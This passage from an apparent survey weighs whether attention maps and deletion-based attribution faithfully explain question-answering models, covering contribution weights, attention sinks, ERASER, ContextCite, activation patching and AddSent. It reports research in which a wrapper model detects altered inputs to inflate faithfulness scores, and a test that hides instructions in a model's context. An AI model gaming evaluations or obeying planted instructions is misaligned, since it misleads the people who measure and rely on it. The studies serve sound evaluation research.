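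Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On news topics, the F1 score only fell from 0.964 to 0.960, so this dataset was not a useful test of whether attention explains predictions. On hospital records of diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained a rival model to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. This was harder than choosing weights text by text, but it worked. On film reviews, one rival scored 0.905 against the original's 0.902, and the average distance between their weights was 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69.

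As a last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave both sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival's weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but this does not establish that the LSTM relied on those words. The rival's answers are just as good, even though its attention is a poor guide to the informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that the result should give pause to anyone looking for one faithful explanation in attention. They left question answering to future work.

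### What carries over to transformers

All these experiments used models with one layer of attention just before the output, or two in some of Serrano and Smith's experiments. Their numerical results do not apply to BERT, because replacing the attention weights in an early layer would change every later vector and attention weight. But Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's hidden states also mix information from different words, so the explanation for the poor results still applies.

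Researchers have since manipulated attention in transformers directly. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax, in all heads and layers. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. The predictions of GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters did not improve or worsen. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses at different distances cancelled out.

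Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's computation without controlling it. Their test is too limited to support such a broad conclusion. They confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, but looked for effects on predictions at 40 to 90 positions. Extra attention to words like "of" and "the" would also be the least likely to matter. For question answering, an experiment that moved attention from one content word to another would be more informative.

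### Why a weight is not a contribution

In a transformer there is also a simple mathematical reason to distrust the weights, since each head multiplies them by value vectors of different lengths. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the weighted vector in place of the weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also took its direction into account. Let $\tilde v_j$ be the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix, and $o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ the head's output for token $i$. The contribution of token $j$ is

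$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\;\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\;\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j).$$

Each token's contribution is the product of its attention weight, the relative length of its vector, and that vector's alignment with the output. The contributions sum to one, like the weights, but they can be negative.

The invented head described earlier gives 0.6 of its weight to "Ireland" in the passage when it updates "Ireland" in the question. In this example, "schools" gets 0.3, "detention" gets 0.1, and the vectors have only two dimensions.

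| Token in the passage | Weight | Vector | Weight × vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.6 | (0.1, 0) | (0.06, 0) | 5.3% |
| schools | 0.3 | (2, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 53.3% |
| detention | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 41.4% |

The weighted vectors sum to the output, (0.96, 0.4), which has a squared length of 1.0816. The contribution of "Ireland" is 0.06 × 0.96 / 1.0816, or about 0.053. In a diagram of the weights, the thickest line would go to the token that contributes least.

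A vector's direction can matter as much. If the vector of "detention" were (−3, 0), it would cancel much of what the other words add, and the output would shrink to (0.36, 0). "Schools" would then contribute 167% of the output, "Ireland" 17% and "detention" −83%.

Kobayashi and colleagues compared attention weights with vector lengths in the smaller BERT, using 992 Wikipedia extracts. The rank correlation was −0.69 for the separator token, which marks the end of each part of the input. Separators get large weights but contribute little to the heads' output. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06, and vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average. The example above, where one vector is 50 times as long as another, is therefore extreme. In BERT, a short vector will seldom cancel a weight of 0.6 on a content word, though the vector's direction may still do so.

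Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure on four generative models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention was the poorest guide to which tokens mattered, the length of the vectors improved on it, and the full contribution formula did best. The same held for Llama 3.1 on three tasks, including yes/no questions about a passage. Because the tests averaged each token's score over all later positions, they are better evidence that the formula measures a token's general importance than that it measures the link between one question word and one passage word.

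Even a large contribution to a head's output may make the answer less likely. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small language models a few labelled examples and asked them to label a new case by the same unstated rule. Some of the heads that responded to the examples made the correct label consistently less likely, and switching them off raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Wang then took the most harmful head in each setting and shuffled the value vectors among the positions while keeping the attention weights fixed, which removed 52% to 83% of the head's negative effect. A thick line to "detention" could likewise come from a head that lowers the score of "detention".

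Attention is also not the only route through a layer. The layer adds the outputs of its heads to the vector the token already has, through what is called a residual or skip connection:

$$h_i^{\text{after}} = h_i^{\text{before}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_i .$$

The formula omits a rescaling step and the feed-forward network. If the vector of "Ireland" was (6, 8) before, the head in the example adds a vector about a tenth as long. Attention maps leave out the skip connection, which carries the earlier vector forward. *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that information in BERT takes this route three times as often as it goes through attention.

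Attention weights are also harder to interpret in later layers because earlier layers mix information between tokens. A later head that attends to "Ireland" may pick up the country, or the fact that the sentence is about school punishments. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by combining the weights of successive layers to trace attention back to the input words.

Rollout did badly in Qiang and colleagues' comparison. On SQuAD 2.0, the 20 words it ranked highest in BERT included an average of 0.48 words from the answer, out of a maximum of 3.84. The average was 1.27 for raw attention and 1.65 for their own method, which combines attention with gradients. They attribute rollout's low score to the deepest layers, where almost uniform weights blur everything from the earlier layers. However, counting answer words is an odd way to test an explanation.

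### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must sum to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when the text contains nothing it responds to. Trained models put this surplus weight on a few tokens with little relevant content, often at the very start of the text. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a generative model with 7 billion parameters, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each from four novels. About 60% of all attention went to sinks. This share was 84% in one early layer and 35% to 39% in the layers where it was lowest. About half of the remaining attention went to the current token or the 64 before it. Content words further back received 18.4% of it, and function words further back, such as "of", received almost as much, 17.3%.

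Distant content words, which an explanation would need to point to in a long document, thus get roughly 7% of the total. Averaging over all heads shows mostly sinks and near neighbours, and almost hides the few heads that attend to earlier occurrences of a word. Picking one head does not solve the problem either. The median head gave only 23% of its non-sink attention to its most common kind of target, so hardly any head specialises in one kind of target.

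The 60% figure depends on Oskin's broad definition of a sink, which includes the start token, the first 64 positions, newlines and any token that took more than 5% of the attention in a stretch of text. In a prompt that begins with a short passage, this rule would discard the supporting fact along with the sinks. Novels also give the model no question to answer, and a model that is looking for an answer may spread its attention differently.

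Sinks are useless as explanations of a model's predictions, but they do affect those predictions. At both layers Oskin tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens harmed predictions more than switching the head off. Attending to a sink seems to let a head add nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone think sinks do somewhat more. In their measurements, the sinks' vectors point against those of other tokens and cancel some of the noise that weak attention to many words would add.

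Leaving sinks out of a diagram can also mislead. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a sink and 0.06 to "Ireland". If the software hides the sink and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, "Ireland" gets a weight of 0.6, and a nearly inactive head appears to have found a match.

### Switching off attention between question and passage

In *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment that was missing from the 2019 debate. They disabled attention in BERT models for extractive question answering, using SQuAD and the Chinese dataset CMRC 2018. They divided the attention weights into four zones, by whether the token being updated and the token it attends to are each in the question or the passage.

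They disabled each zone either throughout fine-tuning, so the model could adapt to losing that kind of attention, or only after normal training. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right, averaged over five training runs.

| Disabled attention | SQuAD, during training | SQuAD, afterwards | CMRC, during training | CMRC, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 80.7 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
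| Question to question | 76.4 | 40.5 | 60.1 | 27.1 |
| Question to passage | 79.9 | 77.5 | 64.5 | 56.4 |
| Passage to question | 12.8 | 4.4 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| Passage to passage | 34.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 28.6 |

BERT can answer almost no questions when the passage's tokens cannot attend to the question. When the question's tokens cannot attend to the passage, its SQuAD score drops by only about 3 points, or by less than 1 if it was trained with that restriction. The invented head in the earlier example attends in this second direction, since it updates "Ireland" in the question from "Ireland" in the passage. Such a link looks like the model searching the passage for a question word, yet BERT still gets most answers right when all attention in that direction is blocked.

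Cui and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because passages are much longer than questions, so disabling attention from the passage affects many more tokens. A more direct reason is that information from the question can reach the span head only through the vectors of the passage's tokens. With that attention disabled, BERT can presumably do little more than guess a likely answer from the passage alone, so the drop to 12.8% was almost bound to happen. The result confirms that information must travel from question to passage, but it does not show which words carry it.

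Disabling attention within the question lowers the SQuAD score by 40 points if it happens after training, but by only 4 if the model can adapt. The 40-point drop is measured on the model we want to explain, but it includes the damage from putting that model in a state that never occurred in training. The 4-point drop avoids this problem, but it is measured on a different model.

To examine individual links more closely, Cui and colleagues removed only the ten highest weights in a zone from a trained model. In the passage-to-question zone, this cut SQuAD accuracy to 45.8%, so high weights there tend to mark links that BERT needs. Within the passage, the same operation left accuracy at 78.4%, although disabling that whole zone had reduced it to 6.9%. Attention between passage words is clearly essential, but the largest weights do not show which links matter. Weights on special tokens were even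 less informative. Models trained without attention to the start token or to either separator did about as well as the original, and blocking all three lowered performance by less than 2 points.

Cui and colleagues call attention a "conditional explanation" on these grounds, and for BERT the main condition is the direction of the link. The useful direction is reversed in a decoder-only model that receives the document first, because that model depends on attention from later tokens back to the passage. The nearest equivalent in BERT is the zone of attention that BERT can most easily do without.

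## How is an explanation tested by intervention?

Cui and colleagues intervened on the model by disabling attention in BERT, then counted the lost answers. Most tests of explanations intervene on the text instead. If certain words explain an answer, removing them should make that answer less likely, and anyone who can run the model can check this.

### Removing words and keeping words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, gave two such tests the names and formulas that later work still uses. Let $x$ be the full input, $r$ the highlighted words, and $m(x)_j$ the probability that the model gives to its original answer $j$. Then

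$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j .$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's original answer after deleting the highlighted words, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, so a low score is good. Either score is negative if the deletion raises that probability.

In extractive question answering, deleting the answer from the passage leaves the model nothing correct to return, which is why Ramnath and colleagues' rationales revealed so little. The invented example below therefore keeps "detention" in the passage throughout and leaves the question unchanged. The explanation highlights "common", "UK" and "Ireland" in the first sentence. The probabilities are for the answer "detention", summed over all its occurrences.

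| Passage given to the model | Probability of "detention" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | |
| Without the three highlighted words | 0.72 | Comprehensiveness 0.18 |
| Without three random words | 0.88 | Comprehensiveness 0.02 |
| Only the highlighted words and "detention" | 0.84 | Sufficiency 0.06 |
| Only three random words and "detention" | 0.80 | Sufficiency 0.10 |

Deleting the highlighted words has nine times the effect of deleting random ones, which is decent evidence for the explanation. The sufficiency score of 0.06 is weaker evidence, even though it looks better, because keeping random words gives almost the same score. In both cases, "detention" is nearly the only answer left to choose.

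The length of the highlight matters too, since deleting more text usually changes the model's prediction more. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues cut as many words as annotators had marked on average. They also averaged the scores over cuts of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, starting with the most important. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still uses both tests, and removes the same number of tokens for every method.

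### Predicting the effect of many deletions

For models that write their answers, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, usually score whole sentences. Their top-$k$ log-probability drop compares the probability of the original response $R$ before and after deleting the $k$ highest-scoring sentences. With $C$ for the context, $C_{-k}$ for the shortened context and $Q$ for the question, it is

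$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{-k}, Q).$$

The formula only measures how likely the old answer has become, so the model does not write a new one in this test. If the answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.72, its natural logarithm drops by 0.22. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 gives the same drop as one from 0.02 to 0.01. This is useful for long responses, whose total probability is tiny because it is a product over many tokens.

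This drop depends only on the sentences at the top of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score takes in all of them. The tester deletes a random selection of sentences, adds up the attribution scores of those that remain, and treats the sum as a prediction. After many such deletions, the tester compares the predictions with the actual probabilities. If $\tau_i$ is the score of sentence $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 when the sentence stays and 0 when it goes, then

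$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{\,p(R \mid C_v, Q)\,\big\},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_i\big\}\Big),$$

where $C_v$ is the context left by deletion $v$ and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose that a method gives three sentences scores of 3, 1 and 0.5:

| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.0 | 0.88 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.5 | 0.89 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
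| 2 only | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The two orders differ only at the top, so the correlation is 0.8. The correlation depends only on the order, so it would be the same if the first sentence scored 10 instead of 3. A high correlation therefore does not confirm that the first sentence matters three times as much as the second.

*ContextCite* computes its scores in much the same way as this test checks them. It fits a linear model to the effects of random deletions and uses the weights as scores. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because a response usually depends on only a few of them. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* lists the top-$k$ drop and the linear datamodeling score as the field's existing measures of faithfulness.

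### Changing the model instead of the text

Deleting words can show which parts of the input matter, but not which parts of the model handled them. For that, researchers change internal vectors while the model runs. The simplest way is to zero an attention head. They replace the output $o^{(h)}$ of head $h$ with zeros at every position, let the later layers run as usual, and measure the effect on the answer $a$:

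$$\Delta_h = \log p(a \mid x) - \log p\big(a \mid x,\ o^{(h)} = 0\big).$$

Setting a head's output to zero may give later layers a combination of inputs that never occurred in training, because heads rarely output exact zeros in normal use. Substituting the head's average output over many other texts is somewhat less disruptive. The side effects can be large, as when Cui and colleagues disabled attention within the question only after training.

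Activation patching takes the replacement values from another run of the same model. It needs two inputs of equal length that lead to different answers. Imagine a clean passage that reads "Detention is common in the UK and Ireland. Suspension is common in Canada and Mexico." The corrupted passage swaps the two pairs of countries, so that the correct answer to the question about the UK and Ireland becomes "suspension". The procedure has four steps:

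1. Run the model on the clean passage and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the corrupted passage.
3. Run the corrupted passage again, but replace one head's output with the stored clean output and let all later layers recompute.
4. In each run, subtract the model's score for "suspension" from its score for "detention" to get a margin $d$, and calculate how much of the difference the replacement recovered:

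$$R_h = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the margin is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, patching the head recovers 5 of the 8 points lost, or 62.5%. This is far better evidence that the head helps match countries than a high attention weight is. Basu and colleagues used patching to look for the circuit that produces extractive answers.

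The result still depends on the choice of passages. "Common" appears in the same places in both, so a head that matches this word would have much the same output in both runs. Patching it would recover almost nothing, even if the model could not answer without it. A high share also does not show what the head passes on, which might be the name of a country or just a signal that one sentence is relevant. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the model needs the head, but backup heads can compensate and make it seem unnecessary.

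### Text unlike anything seen in training

A passage reduced to "common UK Ireland detention" is unlike almost anything in a model's training data. If the model's confidence falls, the deleted words may have mattered, or the broken text itself may have caused the drop.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a model can badly distort the scores by detecting when its input has been altered. They trained a BERT model to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words, or lacked them, and wrapped it around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper passed on the classifier's output for complete texts. It reported full confidence in the original answer when given only the highlighted words, and no confidence in that answer when given only the remaining text.

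The answers and explanations for normal texts stayed the same, but on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.59 for attention and from 0.03 to 0.73 for integrated gradients. Even the score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65. The paper prints the same figures for random highlights on film reviews, so one of the two rows may be an error, but the other methods' scores also rose sharply on both datasets.

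Even without a deliberately built wrapper, an ordinary network may behave differently on text with words deleted, and the scores don't distinguish this from reliance on the missing words. Comparing with random deletions helps if the random words are similar in kind to the words being tested, because deleting "Ireland" breaks a sentence in a different way from deleting "the".

One remedy is to train the model on texts with gaps, but this produces a different model from the one that needed explaining, as Hsia and colleagues point out about retraining. *Noiser* (2025) uses softer versions of both tests, which randomly blank out parts of each token's vector in proportion to the token's importance. These versions distinguish a word scored 0.9 from one scored 0.2, while deletion treats them the same if both are in the highlight. However, a partly blanked vector is hardly more natural as input than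 a text with a missing word.

### Two sentences that state the same fact

Suppose two sentences, A and B, both say that detention is common in the UK and Ireland. The model gives "detention" a probability of 0.9 when at least one is present and 0.1 when both are deleted. As with the words "UK" and "Ireland", deleting only one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter.

Random deletions do better because they sometimes remove both sentences. A straight line fitted to the four possible combinations gives each sentence a weight of 0.4, so both correctly count as important. But the line predicts probabilities of 0.3 with neither sentence, 0.7 with one and an impossible 1.1 with both. *ContextCite* avoids impossible values by fitting log-odds, but it still adds the sentences' effects. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg say that all tests that erase parts of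 the input similarly assume each part contributes independently of the others.

An interaction score drops that assumption for pairs:

$$I_{AB} = p(\text{both}) - p(\text{A only}) - p(\text{B only}) + p(\text{neither}).$$

Here the score is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and a negative score means that either sentence can replace the other. If the model needed both sentences, as with Emily the wolf, the probability might be 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise, giving a score of +0.8.

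*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a more general form of this score on a classifier of user requests. The researchers had planted invented words in its training data, including pairs in which either word was enough to decide the request. For these redundant pairs, the score sorted the words into the right types with an F1 of 0.90. The experiment does not support using the score for words that decide a request alone or only together. Checking every pair also takes a lot of computation, since a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs.

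Real documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied long documents with text, tables and images in which the fact behind an answer appeared more than once. For 41% to 56% of these items, hiding only the marked region did not change the answer, but hiding every copy of the fact did. Random masks of the same size changed only 3.7% to 10.1% of answers, so covering more of the page does not explain the result. Benchmarks can also understate the problem. In one benchmark, filtering out ambiguous cases reduced the share of questions with repeated facts from 21% to 12%.

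### When a test favours methods like itself

On MultiRC, a reading dataset whose questions need information from several sentences, DeYoung and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.213 for LIME. Gradients scored 0.077 and attention 0.036, barely above the 0.029 for random scores. LIME may well be the more faithful method, but it may also have an advantage because it works by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results, which is close to what the test does.

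The overlap is complete for leave-one-out, which deletes each sentence in turn and records the drop in log-probability. No method can beat it on the top-1 log-probability drop, because its top-ranked sentence is the one whose deletion causes the largest drop.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use ablations both to train their method and to test it. The method learns how much weight to give each attention head from 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each. They then score it by the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score. This matches their definition of influence as the effect of removal, and good scores on new examples show that the method predicts such effects. However, the scores cannot show that removal is the right measure of influence. When removal misleads, as it can with broken text or repeated facts, the test can share the method's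 errors and fail to reveal them.

Researchers can test an explanation more independently by planting a known cause. The *ContextCite* study changed the model's response by hiding instructions in the context, so the researchers knew what had caused the change. ContextCite's method ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. But an instruction to ignore everything else is an unusually strong cause, and finding it is probably much easier than telling which of several related sentences led to "detention".

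### Deleting or reversing the supporting sentence

In *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (2022), Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues ran a large-scale experiment in which they removed the text that justified an answer and checked whether the model still gave that answer. They used HotpotQA and CoQA, a dataset of conversations about stories. Annotators have marked the supporting text in both datasets.

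Some CoQA stories repeat the crucial fact later, so the researchers cut each story off after the supporting sentence and then deleted that sentence. If this removed the answer, they put it back on its own so that the models could still select it. "Alan works in an office. He goes to a nearby park after work" became "Alan works in an office. park." A reader can no longer tell where Alan goes after work, so the correct response is "unknown".

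In another version, a language model wrote a new sentence around the answer. One story said that Thomas and Rudy had been friends for almost a year. The replacement said that someone had not seen their family in almost a year, but the larger XLNet still gave "almost a year" as the length of the friendship.

The table shows how often each model gave exactly the original answer, in percent.

| Model | CoQA: intact | CoQA: answer alone | CoQA: new sentence | HotpotQA: intact | HotpotQA: answer alone | HotpotQA: new sentence |
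|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 67.1 | 48.2 | 44.3 | 56.7 | 48.5 | 52.2 |
| BERT, larger | 72.1 | 57.8 | 46.3 | 59.6 | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 71.1 | 51.1 | 28.2 | 56.7 | 59.1 | 15.7 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 77.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 | 64.5 | 70.0 | 18.4 |
| XLNet, smaller | 74.2 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 60.1 | 53.0 | 53.9 |
| XLNet, larger | 78.5 | 44.3 | 42.4 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

Chaturvedi and colleagues suspect that the models rely on superficial cues, such as a colour word near the name in the question. The BERT and XLNet results fit this suspicion, since a new sentence made little difference to them. The RoBERTa results look more like a product of the test. On HotpotQA these models did better without the supporting text, which suggests that the answer at the end was easy to spot because it stood alone. When the answer was inside a new sentence, they rarely picked exactly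 the same words.

HotpotQA also contains no questions whose correct answer is "unknown", and only about 1% of CoQA's training questions have that answer, so the models had little or no practice in declining to answer. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the supporting text is not a cause of the answer, or at least not necessary for it. Only the weaker claim follows, because a model may use the supporting sentence when it is present and otherwise rely on a stray occurrence of "park".

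Two early instruction-following models from OpenAI did not reliably change their answers after the deletion either. With the answer standing alone, text-davinci-002 still gave it for 46.4% of CoQA questions and 14.1% of HotpotQA questions, and text-davinci-003 did so for 28.0% and 25.6%. These models could also have learned some of the answers in training.

In their other intervention, the researchers kept the text natural but rewrote the supporting passages of 275 yes/no questions from CoQA and 159 from HotpotQA by hand so that the correct answer flipped. Only about a tenth of the CoQA changes just added or removed a "no" or "not". In one story, they changed a door that someone had apparently kicked in to an open door, which suggested that the killers had been invited in. The percentages below, calculated from the published accuracies, show the share of initially correct answers that were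 wrong after the rewrite. For a yes/no question, this usually means that the model kept its old answer.

| Model | CoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 47 | 87 |
| BERT, larger | 39 | 86 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 42 | 85 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 29 | 42 |
| XLNet, smaller | 39 | 90 |
| XLNet, larger | 34 | 60 |
| text-davinci-003 | 40 | 43 |

These failures are harder to attribute to the test, because the passages read normally and the models could always answer "yes" or "no". Almost all the HotpotQA questions are about whether two things share a property, such as a nationality, and most of the smaller models seem to have given the same answer whatever was in the passage. But this kind of rewrite changes many words at once, so it tests a highlight on one word less directly than replacing a single fact does.

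As a remedy, Chaturvedi and colleagues trained the models on intact and cut stories together, with "unknown" as the correct answer for the cut ones. The models then gave the original answer for only 5% to 6% of the cut CoQA stories and fewer than 1% of the cut HotpotQA ones. Accuracy on intact texts hardly changed for most models, though the larger XLNet lost about 3 points on both datasets.

The researchers tested what the models had learned on the versions with a new sentence, which they had kept out of training. On CoQA, the RoBERTa models still gave the original answer only 6% of the time, but the smaller BERT did so 36.3% of the time and the larger one 32.9%. BERT had apparently learned in part to spot a stray fragment at the end of a story. The training also made no significant difference to results on the rewritten yes/no questions.

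After this training, deleting the supporting text changed the hidden states much more. In the smaller BERT, the average cosine similarity between the start token's vectors for the full story and for the story without that text fell from 0.97 to 0.33. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the vectors now depend more on the supporting text. They may be right, but a model that has to answer "park" to the full story and "unknown" to the shortened one needs different vectors for the two anyway.

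### Agreement with human-marked evidence

All these interventions are meant to find what caused an answer, whereas many benchmarks check whether an explanation points to evidence that supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the first kind of attribution contributive and the second corroborative. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, contributive attribution should identify that sentence, but corroborative attribution may find nothing because nothing in the text supports the answer.

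In *ExpMRC*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a corroborative benchmark. Annotators marked about 11,000 pieces of evidence for some 4,000 questions in English and Chinese, skipping questions whose evidence merely combined the words of the question and answer. A system must return both an answer and its evidence, and the benchmark uses an F1 score to measure how much that evidence overlaps with what the annotators marked.

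The baselines were deliberately simple. One returned the sentence containing the model's answer. Others returned the sentence that shared the most words with the answer, or with the question and answer together. The remaining baseline was a model trained to predict evidence from automatically made examples. These are the evidence scores on the test sets, using the larger language models:

| Source of the evidence | SQuAD | CMRC 2018 | RACE+ (multiple choice) |
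|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence containing the answer | 89.6 | 70.6 | – |
| Sentence most similar to the answer | 85.7 | 63.0 | 36.8 |
| Sentence most similar to question and answer | 85.1 | 71.0 | 42.5 |
| Trained evidence predictor | 76.1 | 58.4 | 41.3 |
| People | 92.9 | 94.6 | 90.5 |

On SQuAD, returning the sentence that contains the answer as the explanation scores within about 3 points of humans. This rule uses nothing from inside the model and would give the same explanation for "detention" however the model had found that answer, so its high score is not evidence of faithfulness. Scores are much lower on multiple-choice questions because the correct option often does not appear word for word in the passage, so they are not evidence of unfaithfulness either. Cui and colleagues note that a textual explanation need not describe a model's inner workings, so the benchmark measures plausibility.

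Ranking explanation methods by plausibility can give the opposite order from ranking them by the effect of deletion. On film reviews, where DeYoung and colleagues' model classified almost every text correctly, attention agreed best with the words people had marked, scoring 0.417 out of 1 against 0.280 for LIME. But deleting LIME's words lowered the model's confidence by 0.187, a measure called comprehensiveness, while deleting attention's lowered it by 0.129. On BoolQ, attention's scores were further apart, at 0.525 for agreement and 0.010 for comprehensiveness, but that model had an F1 of only 0.471 on yes/no questions. It had hardly learned the task, so there may have been little in its behavior to explain.

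Automatic metrics do not reliably measure even whether cited evidence supports an answer. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight of these metrics with human judgements of support. On short claims, the best was a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, which scored 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50. On a dataset of long answers, the same model scored 0.53, while a measure of word-vector similarity scored 0.91.

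In a separate test, Ding and colleagues used several scoring methods to match answer sentences to their source passages among distractors that shared many of the same words. Plain word overlap ranked a distractor first 22.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for similarity between sentence vectors. Vector similarity is the better way to find a related passage, but neither method runs the model that wrote the answer.

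## When is word matching the model's own shortcut?

Counting shared words is a crude way to find the source of an answer, but a question-answering model may do something similar. If it does, an explanation that links matching words would be faithful, and it would show that the model processes text poorly.

The two shortcuts that matter most here are picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question and picking the only phrase of the expected type, such as a place for a "where" question. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) gives an example in which the question asks where the author of *Thoughts on Machiavelli* was born, and the passage contains the words "He was born in Germany". A careful reader works out that "he" is Leo Strauss and that Strauss wrote the book, but a model could skip both steps and choose the place name closest to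 "born".

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also measured how well the two shortcuts work together. Their program picked the sentence that shared the most words with the question, then looked in it for a named entity of the expected type. Its F1 score was only 26.7 on SQuAD and 21.5 on Quoref, a dataset whose questions require working out what pronouns and similar expressions refer to. These scores probably understate what matching can do, because the program could return only named entities. On the detention question, it could find the right sentence but could not return "detention" as the answer.

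Word matching helps a model more on SQuAD than on some other datasets. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports that the content-word overlap between question and passage is 49% for SQuAD and 38% for OneStop, another reading-comprehension dataset.

### Sentences built to match the question

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether models depend on such cues by adding a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. Their method, AddSent, has four steps:

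1. Change the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
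4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard sentences that contradict the real answer. Of the remaining versions, use the one that gives the model its worst score.

When the worst candidate sentence was added to each passage, the average F1 score of sixteen models, all older than BERT, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With a randomly chosen candidate instead, it fell to about 47, while people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

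Other details suggest word matching. One of these models resisted the distractor more often when the original passage repeated four consecutive words from the question, which happened in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. Distractors were also less effective on short questions, because changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the distractor to share with it.

AddSent cannot separate the two shortcuts because its sentences contain both words from the question and an answer of the right type. One example suggests that shared words can be enough to mislead a model. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption". But overlap with the question does not explain every error. Adding ten common English words, chosen by searching for the combination that harmed the model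 most, lowered the average F1 of the four models from 75.7 to 46.1, though none were deliberately taken from the question.

Training on AddSent examples raised one model's F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. Jia and Liang then moved the distractor to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, and the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

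In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) repeated the test on newer extractive models. ELECTRA-base, which is about the size of the smaller BERT, gave exactly the right answer to 85.5% of ordinary SQuAD questions and 68.9% of AddSent questions. The much smaller ELECTRA-small scored 78.2% and 54.0%, although the study's error tables imply a lower AddSent score of about 41%.

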